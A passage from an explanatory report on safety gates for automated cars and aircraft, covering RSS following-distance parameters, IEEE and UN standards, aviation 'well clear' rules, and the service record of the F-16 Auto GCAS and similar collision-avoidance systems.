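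These studies also treat a failure rate of 1% per run as a good result, but a car that crashed on one journey in a hundred would be useless. Conformal prediction needs more data to reach lower rates. A tolerated rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 calibration examples, and direct testing requires about three million runs without a failure to support the same rate at 95% confidence. Engineers can produce that many runs in a simulator, but the result would then hold only for the simulator's roads, sensors and drivers.

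Stopping also works less well for larger machines. A small robot in a deadlock can wait for someone to move it, but a car that stops on a motorway obstructs the traffic behind it. Kim and colleagues expect that even on real robots their method will need further work on sensor errors, unmodelled motion and computation time.

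## How driving data, standards and regulations set the values

A safety gate's proof holds for whatever response time, braking and acceleration the designer enters, so it can't show which values to choose. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few of the emergencies in which those values matter. Engineers can measure their own car on a test track, but for other drivers and pedestrians they have to decide how much bad behaviour to allow for. Standards bodies and regulators have settled only part of that question.

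### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The usual criterion is that a gate should account for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes the main standard on the subject, defined the term in slides on a late draft as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence" (IEEE, 2022).

The argument for this criterion is that a gate prepared for everything physically possible would stop traffic. Koopman and colleagues describe a street lined with parked cars, where a child could run out from behind any of them. If automated cars assumed that a child would run out from behind every parked car at the worst possible moment, the street would be gridlocked all day. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) gives the example of a race car that brakes at 4 g.

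The argument is stronger for some parameters than for others. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, the RSS gap is 34.1 m if the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the leader might brake at 4 g, the gap rises to 54 m, which is long but would still let traffic move. No following distance protects against the child, so in that case the car would have to crawl or stop.

Koopman and colleagues object to bounds that hold only most of the time, and their objection applies here. If one driver in 10,000 brakes harder than the assumed value, the proof covers only the other 9,999, so the safety claim also depends on how often such braking occurs. That frequency is hard to measure. Koopman and colleagues mention one failure in a billion hours as a typical target for life-critical systems, and supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of recordings with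 no exceptions. Weast co-wrote both this objection and the race car paper, so the two positions don't come from opposing groups.

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) quantifies the criterion. A situation is foreseeable if its likelihood on real roads is above a threshold, which someone has to choose, and a collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive driver would avoid it. The method estimates from driving data how often each combination of speeds and distances occurs, then simulates the driver in randomly drawn cases. It draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards, which reduces the number of simulations needed.

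Intel has treated the choice of RSS parameters as a decision for society. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes them as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" that can differ from place to place. A society can decide how much risk it accepts from other drivers, but its preferences do not affect a car's stopping distance.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

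IEEE (2022) published the standard, IEEE 2846-2022, in April of that year. For a set of common driving situations, it lists the properties of other road users for which developers must assume a limit. The draft slides give these examples:

| Situation | Other road user | Limits the developer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Vehicle ahead | Highest braking |
| Driving between two vehicles | Vehicle behind | Highest acceleration, lowest braking, longest response time |
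| Driving side by side | Neighbouring vehicle | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| Approaching a crossing | Pedestrian | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |

The limits in the slides are symbols without values, such as $\beta \le \beta_{\max}$ for how hard the vehicle ahead brakes. The standard therefore determines which assumptions a gate needs and leaves the numbers to the developer. One company can assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² and another can assume up to 10 m/s², and both follow the standard if each can argue that harder braking is not reasonably foreseeable.

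The standard does not cover perception or prediction errors, and IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The standard lists ways to check that a safety model uses the required assumptions, from formal methods to road tests, but sets no pass mark.

The working group also reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. The choice of study matters a lot, because the highest pedestrian speed was 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at an intersection and 12.4 m/s for a running jaywalker, which is close to the top speed of the fastest sprinters. At these speeds, someone 5 m from a car's path would reach it in 2.8 s, 1.1 s or 0.4 s. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² without delay needs 1.7 s to stop, so it has enough time only at the lowest of these pedestrian speeds.

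IEEE (2025) published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, to help developers find values. The developer first identifies which situations and road users from IEEE 2846 apply, then chooses values that suit the context and updates them as the situation develops. Finally, the developer analyses how the safety model behaves with these values and compares the result with performance targets. If the targets include smooth driving or short journeys, this last step could favour values that are too permissive. Updating the values during a drive also requires the precautions described earlier for gates whose settings change.

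An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds further situations and road users. Its planned scope included merging lanes, lane changes and guidance on combining simple situations into more complex ones. Like the original, it does not prescribe how the automated car should behave, according to IEEE. The approved draft did not go on sale until May 2026. At that time, IEEE (2026) listed eight companies as the working group's voting members, among them Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, so the companies that need the assumptions also write the list of them. Regulators occasionally attended as observers.

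### The starting values in Intel's library

Software needs numerical values even if a standard doesn't specify them. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS library, suggests initial values and explains most of them.

| Parameter | Initial value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Response time of the automated car | 1 s | Shorter than a person's |
| Response time of all other cars | 2 s | Common-sense value for human drivers |
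| Highest acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | Ordinary cars reach 3.4 to 7 m/s² at low speed |
| Lowest braking of the follower | 4 m/s² | Rule of thumb in German driving schools |
| Highest braking of the leader | 8 m/s² | Same rule of thumb |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | Cars must be able to pass in neighbouring lanes |
| Lowest sideways braking | 0.8 m/s² | Same reason |

Intel calls these values a conservative starting point and leaves them open to discussion. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, Intel's values require a gap of 65.8 m, nearly twice the 34.1 m from Hasuo's example values. Most of the difference comes from Intel's longer response time and higher acceleration.

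The value for the leader's braking is less cautious. In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast calculated the average braking of six cars from their published stopping distances. They ranged from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3, so all six brake harder than the library assumes. A follower would need a gap of 74.9 m behind the Porsche. If it were 65.8 m behind, accelerated for the full second and then braked at only 4 m/s², it would hit the Porsche at 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). According to Intel's documentation, modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², but a large difference between the two braking values makes the car too defensive for dense traffic.

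Drivers in Germany commonly follow a rule of keeping a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 25 m at 50 km/h. The library's values require 41.4 m at that speed. Intel suggests assuming that a car never accelerates beyond the speed limit. Under this assumption, the required gap falls to 25.9 m if the follower is already at the limit, which is 0.9 m more than the German rule. The gate can enforce the assumption for its own car by preventing it from exceeding the limit.

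Intel decided against a related shortcut, which would drop the assumed acceleration whenever the automated car does not plan to speed up. The gate would then have to account for every unintended acceleration, such as on a downhill slope. If regulators adopted the formula, the car would also have to keep the full distance whether or not it planned to speed up.

The sideways acceleration values came from the width of the lane. In a 3 m lane, a 2 m wide car has half a metre on each side. At 0.2 m/s², a car drifts 0.4 m during a response time of 2 s and another 0.1 m while it corrects at 0.8 m/s², which uses up the half metre. If the gate assumed a higher drift acceleration, it would treat two cars in neighbouring lanes as a danger to each other even when both drive straight. The calculation shows what the gate must assume for traffic to flow, but it is not evidence that drivers never swerve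 faster. A car that kept to both limits would take about 6 s to move across one lane.

### Fitting the values to recorded driving

Another option is to derive the values from how people drive. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) developed an optimisation method for this and evaluated the result on driving data from Los Angeles. Collisions are rare in this kind of data, so they designed the method to work without large amounts of crash data and to cross-check safe driving against safety-critical driving.

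Gaps recorded at a single speed cannot identify the parameters. At 20 m/s and without acceleration, a response time of 1 s with braking of 4 m/s² gives a gap of 45 m behind a leader that brakes at 8 m/s², and so does a response time of 0.5 s with braking of 3.33 m/s². At 10 m/s the gaps differ, at 16.3 m and 13.8 m respectively, so the data must cover a range of speeds.

Values that fit driving data well can also be unsafe. Drivers often follow more closely than would be safe if the car ahead braked hard, and they usually avoid a crash because hard braking is rare. Values fitted to such driving reflect what people tolerate, so a gate that uses them carries the same risk.

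In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used recorded driving to test a less conservative version of the rule. They extracted 6,146 car-following episodes, including 223 near-crashes, from a study of everyday freeway driving in Shanghai. They replaced the highest possible acceleration in the formula with the car's acceleration in the previous time step (if positive) and added a fixed gap for standstill. They built the original and modified rules into two conventional car-following controllers and ran the controllers in the recorded episodes.

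The modified rule allowed higher average speeds, gentler acceleration and smaller gaps. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with the human driver. In most near-crashes, the modified rule raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 s with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 s with the other.

These results are encouraging for the average case, but the change removes part of the proof. The gap is too short if a car has held a steady speed and its learned controller then accelerates during the response time. The gate would therefore have to cap the acceleration, as in Sidorenko and colleagues' version of the rule.

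### Road capacity

Wider gaps between cars reduce a road's capacity. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that RSS leads to long following distances that reduce traffic efficiency, and set out to improve the rule for adaptive cruise control. Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 traffic simulation by Mattas and colleagues that compared RSS with human drivers on a freeway under various RSS parameter values.

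Lane capacity depends strongly on these values. If every car is 4.7 m long, drives at 20 m/s (72,000 m per hour) and keeps exactly the required gap, the number of cars that pass a point in one lane each hour is 72,000 m divided by the sum of the gap and the car length.

| Rule | Gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's example values | 34.1 m | 1,850 |
| Same, with own braking of 6 m/s² | 16.5 m | 3,400 |
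| Same, with the car ahead treated as stationary | 59.1 m | 1,130 |
| Intel's initial values | 65.8 m | 1,020 |
| Intel's initial values, no acceleration | 45.0 m | 1,450 |
| German half-speed rule | 36.0 m | 1,770 |

Switching from Intel's initial values to Hasuo's in the same formula raises the capacity by about 80%. The assumed acceleration alone accounts for about half of that difference. Removing this assumption does not reduce safety if the gate prevents the car from accelerating, so it is a better way to gain capacity than changing the braking values.

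Real traffic is less orderly than this. Cars differ in speed, and other drivers tend to move into long gaps, so the automated car has to drop back again. Simulations can include such effects, but their results then also depend on how they model human drivers.

### UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it requires a minimum time gap to the car in front that grows from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s (26.7 m) at 60 km/h.

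| Rule at 60 km/h, both cars at the same speed | Gap |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 26.7 m |
| RSS, Intel's initial values | 51.9 m |
| RSS, same values without acceleration | 34.0 m |
| RSS, same without acceleration, own braking of 6 m/s² | 22.5 m |

The UN distance is enough only if the car brakes fairly hard. Suppose the car takes 1 s to respond and does not accelerate before braking. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the car must brake at 5.1 m/s² to stop behind it. According to IEEE's slides, German rules allow designers to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². If the leader brakes that hard, the car must brake at 5.8 m/s². The UN regulation classes any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. The UN distance therefore requires emergency braking in the worst case, whereas RSS with Intel's values has the car brake at a rate most passengers would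 accept.

As well as a following distance, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap. This requirement specifies the outcome, and the manufacturer must find a combination of response time and braking that achieves it.

A different test applies to vehicles that cut in from another lane. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured shortly after the vehicle crosses the lane marking, is more than

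$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. If the automated car drives at 60 km/h and the other vehicle enters at 40 km/h, the limit is 0.81 s, or a gap of 4.5 m. The car closes 1.9 m of this before its braking takes effect and the remaining 2.6 m while it slows to 40 km/h at 6 m/s².

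With Intel's values and no acceleration, the RSS distance for the same two speeds is 43.7 m. The UN criterion assumes that the intruding vehicle keeps its speed, and marks the point at which a collision becomes the system's fault. RSS assumes that the vehicle may brake hard immediately. A gate designed only to pass the UN criterion would protect the car when another vehicle cuts in, but not if that vehicle then brakes.

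*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* quotes the principle that such limits are based on the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver. The regulation's guidance models this driver as braking after a 0.75 s delay, with a maximum deceleration of 0.774 g. A collision that this driver could not avoid does not count as a failure of the automated system.

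### From fixed thresholds to a safety case

The EU's first draft rules for fully automated vehicles combined general duties with numerical limits. Elli and Weast, who worked for Intel and Mobileye and so had an interest in promoting RSS, analysed the draft in 2021. The draft required "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front but did not define it. For lane changes, it required a time to collision of at least 4 s for a vehicle approaching from behind. If that vehicle drives at 50 km/h and the automated car at 20 km/h, the gap must be at least 33.3 m.

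They found this threshold too strict at low speeds and too lax at high ones. A speed difference of 1 m/s always requires 4 m, whether the cars drive at 5 m/s or 25 m/s. If both cars have the same speed, the required gap is zero, although a separate clause demanded a one-second gap at the start of the manoeuvre in that case. They proposed a threshold that depends on both speeds, the braking $\beta$ and the response time:

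$$\text{TTC} \ge \frac{v_r + v_f}{2\beta} + \rho.$$

With braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 1 s, this reduces the 33.3 m to 21.8 m. But the proposed formula still requires no gap when the speeds are equal. Whether it gives a smaller gap than the draft also depends on the values chosen. With the initial values in Intel's own library for a human driver behind, the full RSS formula requires 50 m even without acceleration, which is more than the draft did.

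The same issue arises at intersections, where the draft required a car turning across oncoming traffic to leave 4 s, or 33 m if the oncoming vehicle approaches at 30 km/h. Elli and Weast's alternative requires 1.7 s, or 14 m. If the turning car has not cleared the lane in time, the oncoming driver, who has the right of way, has just enough room to react within a second and stop by braking at 6 m/s², which is harder than the UN's threshold for an emergency.

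The EU adopted its rules in August 2022 as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The latest international rules rely more on the manufacturer's own evidence. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They are meant to replace separate national approaches with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

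There are two texts because countries belong to different UN agreements. One is a UN Regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as number 185. The other is a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put it into effect through its own rule-making, and describes the regulation's method as "safety assurance".

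The manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicle goes on sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. These duties do not set a distance or a braking rate. In September 2026, the UN working party was still reviewing a revised draft of the guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

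A manufacturer can use IEEE 2846 to show that its safety case considers the right assumptions, and IEEE 3321 to explain how it found their values. An assessor must still judge whether a given value, such as a braking limit of 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, is conservative enough. This is more flexible than a fixed threshold, which could impose a motorway value on city streets. But without a common minimum, two assessors may accept different values for similar cars.

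### Runtime assurance and "well clear" in aviation

Aviation has a standard for the gate itself, ASTM F3269, which describes how to use runtime assurance for an aircraft function too complex to verify fully. It uses a monitor and a switch like those of the Simplex architecture. Designers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback to a level that matches the hazard. The standard does not set one trigger value for all aircraft, so each design team has to derive its own from the aircraft's manoeuvres, sensors and delays.

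*Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026) applies the RSS car-following distance to air taxis that fly one behind another along a corridor, alongside a separate minimum distance based on near mid-air collisions (NMACs). It assumes that each aircraft can slow down at a comfortable rate as it nears the RSS distance. The paper notes that the rule's effect on traffic flow is not guaranteed, so it also calculates safe gaps between arrival times.

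Pilots must stay "well clear" of other aircraft, but the rules do not say how far that is, and pilots had always judged it by eye. Regulators needed a number for uncrewed aircraft, so a research panel set up by US government agencies defined well clear as a volume around the aircraft, chosen by collision risk. The panel used simulated encounters in which neither aircraft took avoiding action, and adjusted the size of the volume until about 5% of losses of well clear led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

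The standards body RTCA put the result into its DO-365 standard for larger uncrewed aircraft. Two aircraft are no longer well clear if they are within 450 ft vertically, would pass within 4,000 ft horizontally and have a "modified tau" of 35 s or less. Modified tau estimates the time until the aircraft are within a distance $D$ of each other, here 4,000 ft:

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - D^2}{r\,r_v},$$

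where $r$ is the horizontal distance and $r_v$ the rate at which it closes. For two aircraft that approach head-on at 800 ft/s, the limit is about 28,600 ft. In the earlier example with the same closing speed, an ACAS X advisory to climb had to come by 8,900 ft, so a remote pilot has nearly 25 s between losing well clear and the last moment for that advisory.

The panel originally recommended a vertical limit of 700 ft. RTCA reduced it because aircraft often pass legally with 500 ft between them, and the larger volume would have counted these normal encounters as violations. The smaller volume excludes many harmless encounters but none of the NMACs, so the percentage of violations that become NMACs rises even if every aircraft flies exactly as before. To know how many collisions the rule allows per flight hour, engineers also need the number of encounters and the share that the avoidance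 system fails to resolve.

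## What gates in service show about early and late intervention

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it since late 2014, so there is a record of how it performed in real emergencies. Because the primary controller is a human pilot, this record is evidence about gates but not about learned controllers.

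### The latest moment to pull up

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, this recovery starts at the last instant. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA.

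That instant depends heavily on the aircraft's dive angle. Suppose an aircraft flies at 600 ft/s (about 355 knots) over flat ground, needs 1 s to roll level and keeps its speed during the pull-up.

| Dive angle | Height lost per second before the pull-up | Latest height to start the recovery | Height 1.5 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 104 ft | 150 ft | 300 ft |
| 30° | 300 ft | 670 ft | 1,120 ft |
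| 60° | 520 ft | 1,840 ft | 2,620 ft |

The last column uses the designers' 1.5 s limit for counting a recovery as nuisance-free. Any buffer for errors in the map, the sensors or the predicted path has to fit within the difference between the last two columns, which is 450 ft in the 30° dive but only 150 ft in the 10° dive.

A trigger at a fixed height would work badly. At 670 ft, it would be just in time for the 30° dive, about 5 s too early for the 10° dive and far too late for the 60° dive. Earlier projects had measured nuisance by height above the ground. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Auto GCAS team measured it by time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or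 later than they intended.

The team used the term "nuisance budget" for the time between the end of the nuisance period and the last possible recovery. Lyons and colleagues report that one equation approximates the time criterion for all aircraft, because the recovery manoeuvre already reflects each aircraft's agility. The limit on excessive caution may therefore transfer between aircraft more easily than the floor, which depends on each aircraft's prediction errors.

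Engineers can also widen protection while reducing the potential for nuisance interventions. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that small changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries and altitude buffers did both. A more accurate prediction needs less buffer, so the gate can wait longer without reducing safety. Lockheed Martin's page describes the manoeuvre but doesn't give the buffer's size, so outsiders can't check how much of the nuisance budget it uses.

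### Why avoiding the ground ranks third

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, not to impede the mission, and to avoid collisions with the ground. The F-16's history explains why avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, came last. Engineers had already fitted six different warning systems, but a developer quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine said the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, and no warning could save an unconscious pilot.

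If a gate prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots switch it off for a third of their flights, it prevents about 65% overall. A gate that intervenes later and prevents only 90% does better if pilots always leave it on. This calculation depends on people being able to disable the gate, as F-16 pilots can. A learned controller cannot disable its gate unless its designers allow it to, so the argument for late intervention is weaker there, although passengers and operators may still object to an overcautious vehicle.

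Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended mainly on its ability to avoid false alarms. The pilots also liked the familiar recovery manoeuvre and two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The interviews can't show how ordinary squadron pilots behave, and several of the researchers worked for organisations involved in the programme.

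A gate can also follow "do no harm" by not acting. FAA VAIL Project gives the example of a system that inhibits itself when it can't verify its orientation sensors, because a pull-up based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. The gate is therefore unavailable when its sensors fail, which may be when a pilot with faulty instruments needs it most.

The pilot's authority to override the gate creates a similar conflict. The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time. Mark Skoog, a member of the team, said in a passage reproduced by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR that an override lasting 0.3 s could make the aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude. The team concluded that total override authority reduced protection. Lockheed Martin says the F-16 system still has an override function.

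### Rescues and crashes

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to the cockpit's audio warnings or to his instructor's first two radio calls. Auto GCAS took over around the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

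JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the latest count, in which the company credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An undated page by the developers at the Air Force Research Laboratory, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The system has also rescued at least one aircraft of another type, an F-22 in June 2020, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Lockheed Martin's page lists rescues but not unwanted recoveries, so the public count covers only one side of the trade-off.

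The record of losses is less clear. FAA VAIL Project states that the F-16 had no accident in which a controllable aircraft hit the ground in the more than eight years after Auto GCAS was installed. Yet two fatal crashes in that period look like the kind it was built to prevent:

- On 4 April 2018, an F-16 hit the ground 57 degrees nose-low. Air Combat Command's investigators found that the pilot had lost consciousness from g-forces during a display manoeuvre.
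- On 8 December 2020, an F-16 crashed in a Michigan forest at night. The aircraft had lost reliable GPS shortly after take-off and the pilot was trying to realign its navigation system, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* reports that he had become disoriented in bad weather.

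The claim of no such accidents can be true only for aircraft with a working Auto GCAS. Popular Science, citing the Air Force Safety Center, reports that roughly two thirds of F-16s have the system. If an aircraft without it crashes, the crash is not evidence about the system's settings. If the system was installed but had inhibited itself, the crash is a consequence of "do no harm", and if it was active, it may have triggered too late. These three cases call for different remedies, so a count of crashes alone can't show whether the floor is right.

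### A light aircraft with the opposite balance

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of the trade-off for a similar gate for small aircraft, using software that NASA had tuned for the Cessna 172. This aircraft climbs too weakly for any one manoeuvre to be reliable, so the gate chooses between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right.

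In more than 60,000 simulated scenarios, the gate's protection rate was 98.45%. When run on records of over 8,000 real flights, about 3,000 hours in total, it activated unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the flights, or roughly one affected flight for every hour flown. Most of these activations came near airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground on purpose. Touch-and-go landings and emergency-landing practice triggered the gate, even though it suppressed activations in zones around runways.

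The 98.45% is close to the F-16 designers' goal of preventing up to 98% of historical ground collisions. Neither number measures how often the gate interrupts a normal flight. If the test flights were typical, a pilot who flies twice a week would get about 35 unwanted activations a year from the Cessna gate.

The flight records held only position, altitude and ground speed, so Hook and colleagues had to estimate the bank angle, pitch and other inputs. They traced at least one false activation to an error in the recorded elevation. The true nuisance rate of an installed system could therefore be lower, but errors of this kind are unlikely to explain false activations on a third of all flights.

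In the simulations, most activations left a comfortable gap above the terrain, so the gate could often have waited longer. But triggering later on all flights would reduce nuisance activations while making matters worse near stall speed and in very mountainous terrain, where many of the failures happened. The predicted path was also less accurate for left turns, and the protection rate was 96.61% for left-turning climbs compared with 98.78% for right-turning ones. Better prediction of left turns would address that difference more directly than a larger buffer.

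### Collision risk and alerts in TCAS and ACAS X

The airliner systems described earlier face the same trade-off, but they advise a pilot instead of taking control. A late alert may not leave the pilot enough time to comply. If alerts are frequent and usually unnecessary, the pilot may respond slowly or not at all, and the assumption that the pilot responds within 5 s no longer holds.

Most early alerts are bound to be unnecessary because few encounters would end in a near mid-air collision. For example, if a system alerted at every loss of "well clear", the 5% figure given earlier means that 19 out of 20 of those encounters would have ended safely without the alert.

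Raising the alert penalty in ACAS X reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to escape, so engineers have to judge a new system by its risk and alerts together. A setting is a clear improvement on TCAS only if it reduces either collision risk or alerts without increasing the other.

Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2017) note in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* that ACAS X had no precisely stated set of requirements. Its informal goal was to improve on TCAS in both safety and alerting. TCAS is a reasonable benchmark because it has been in service for decades with few mid-air collisions. But because this goal compares average performance over many encounters, it is not a floor in the sense used for RSS or barrier functions. A system can meet it and still give bad advice in particular states. The proofs described earlier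 exposed such states in early versions of ACAS X, and Kouskoulas and colleagues add that standard simulation and testing had missed hundreds of millions of them.

Alerting pilots earlier can also prevent fewer collisions, because pilots obey less often when most alerts are unnecessary. In a hypothetical case, an early alert would prevent 98% of collisions if pilots always obeyed, but they obey only 80% of the time, so it prevents 78%. A later alert would prevent 92% if pilots always obeyed, and they obey it 95% of the time, so it prevents 87%. A simulation that assumes pilots always obey therefore favours alerting too early.

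### False braking on the road

A car that brakes for no reason endangers the people behind it. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking within nine months. That is roughly one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but it doesn't measure how often the cars braked unnecessarily, because many drivers never complain, some may complain about justified braking, and the figure doesn't account for distance travelled.

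In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after motorcyclists ran into the back of two of its automated test cars that had braked suddenly. Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles in 2025 because of unexpected hard braking. An automated car's gate can contribute to a rear-end collision, even though police may blame the following driver. The RSS following rule ensures only that a car will not hit the one ahead, so a gate can satisfy the rule and still cause this kind of crash.

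How hard the car brakes matters as much as how often it brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the human driver behind needs 2 s to respond and can brake at 8 m/s².

| False braking by the car in front | Its own stopping distance | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40 m |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 16 m |

The figures support Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument for gradual braking. A gate set to brake gently has to start 25 m earlier and will probably activate falsely more often, but each false activation gives the following driver much more room. Counting false activations without measuring how hard the gate brakes would therefore favour a gate that brakes late and hard.

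Late intervention is harder to find in crash records because it looks like an ordinary collision. Investigators must determine whether the system detected the obstacle, whether it predicted a crash, and whether the brakes had enough time. A more cautious distance setting can't correct a missed detection.

Public records of how rule-based checkers over learned planners perform in service are hard to find, and so are the margins companies use in these checkers. A useful record would list each intervention with the planner's proposed action, the gate's replacement, the distances at that moment and the mileage between interventions. Without the proposed action, outsiders can't distinguish a well-behaved planner from a permissive gate, since both produce few interventions.

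### Rare failures and settings nobody tried

Unwanted interventions are easy to identify from service records because they happen often enough to count and the people affected notice them. Rescues show that a gate can work outside the laboratory, with real sensors and an incapacitated pilot, but estimating how often it fails requires far more data.

Before the F-16 system entered service, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.18% at 95% confidence. But the test pilots knew a recovery was coming, and recoveries on the same flight shared sensors and weather, so the real uncertainty is greater.

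The rescues give a much weaker limit. Even if Auto GCAS had worked in all 12 real F-16 emergencies it encountered, the data would support only a protection rate above 78% at the same confidence. Supporting 98% would take 149 emergencies without a failure, or well over a century at about one rescue a year. The 98% figure therefore rests on the analysis of past accidents, and the service record neither confirms nor contradicts it.

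A rescue also does not show whether a less cautious setting would have worked. In the May 2016 case, the aircraft had been losing more than 900 ft per second on average and recovered somewhere below 3,000 ft. Depending on the exact height, the remaining margin could have been anywhere from almost zero to about three seconds. Investigators with the full flight data could simulate later recoveries, but they would have to model the aircraft correctly and decide what to assume about the pilot, who woke up and helped.

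Replaying old flights works better for testing a more cautious gate than a less cautious one. Hook and colleagues could count the Cessna gate's unwanted activations because the recorded pilots had flown without it and landed safely. When a gate is already installed, the recording after each intervention shows what the gate did, not what the pilot would have done a second later, so in some apparent rescues the pilot may have been about to recover.

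People may also change their behaviour once they know the gate's limits. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could use the arrows on the display to fly closer to the ground, or treat the system as a combat tool. Data collected under one setting would then underestimate the danger under another.

A learned controller could need the gate far more often than F-16 pilots do. With one real emergency a year across the fleet, a gate that fails once in 1,000 interventions would lose an aircraft about once in 1,000 years. If a controller trained for speed needed a safety-critical intervention every hour, a gate with the same failure rate would fail about once every 1,000 hours of driving.
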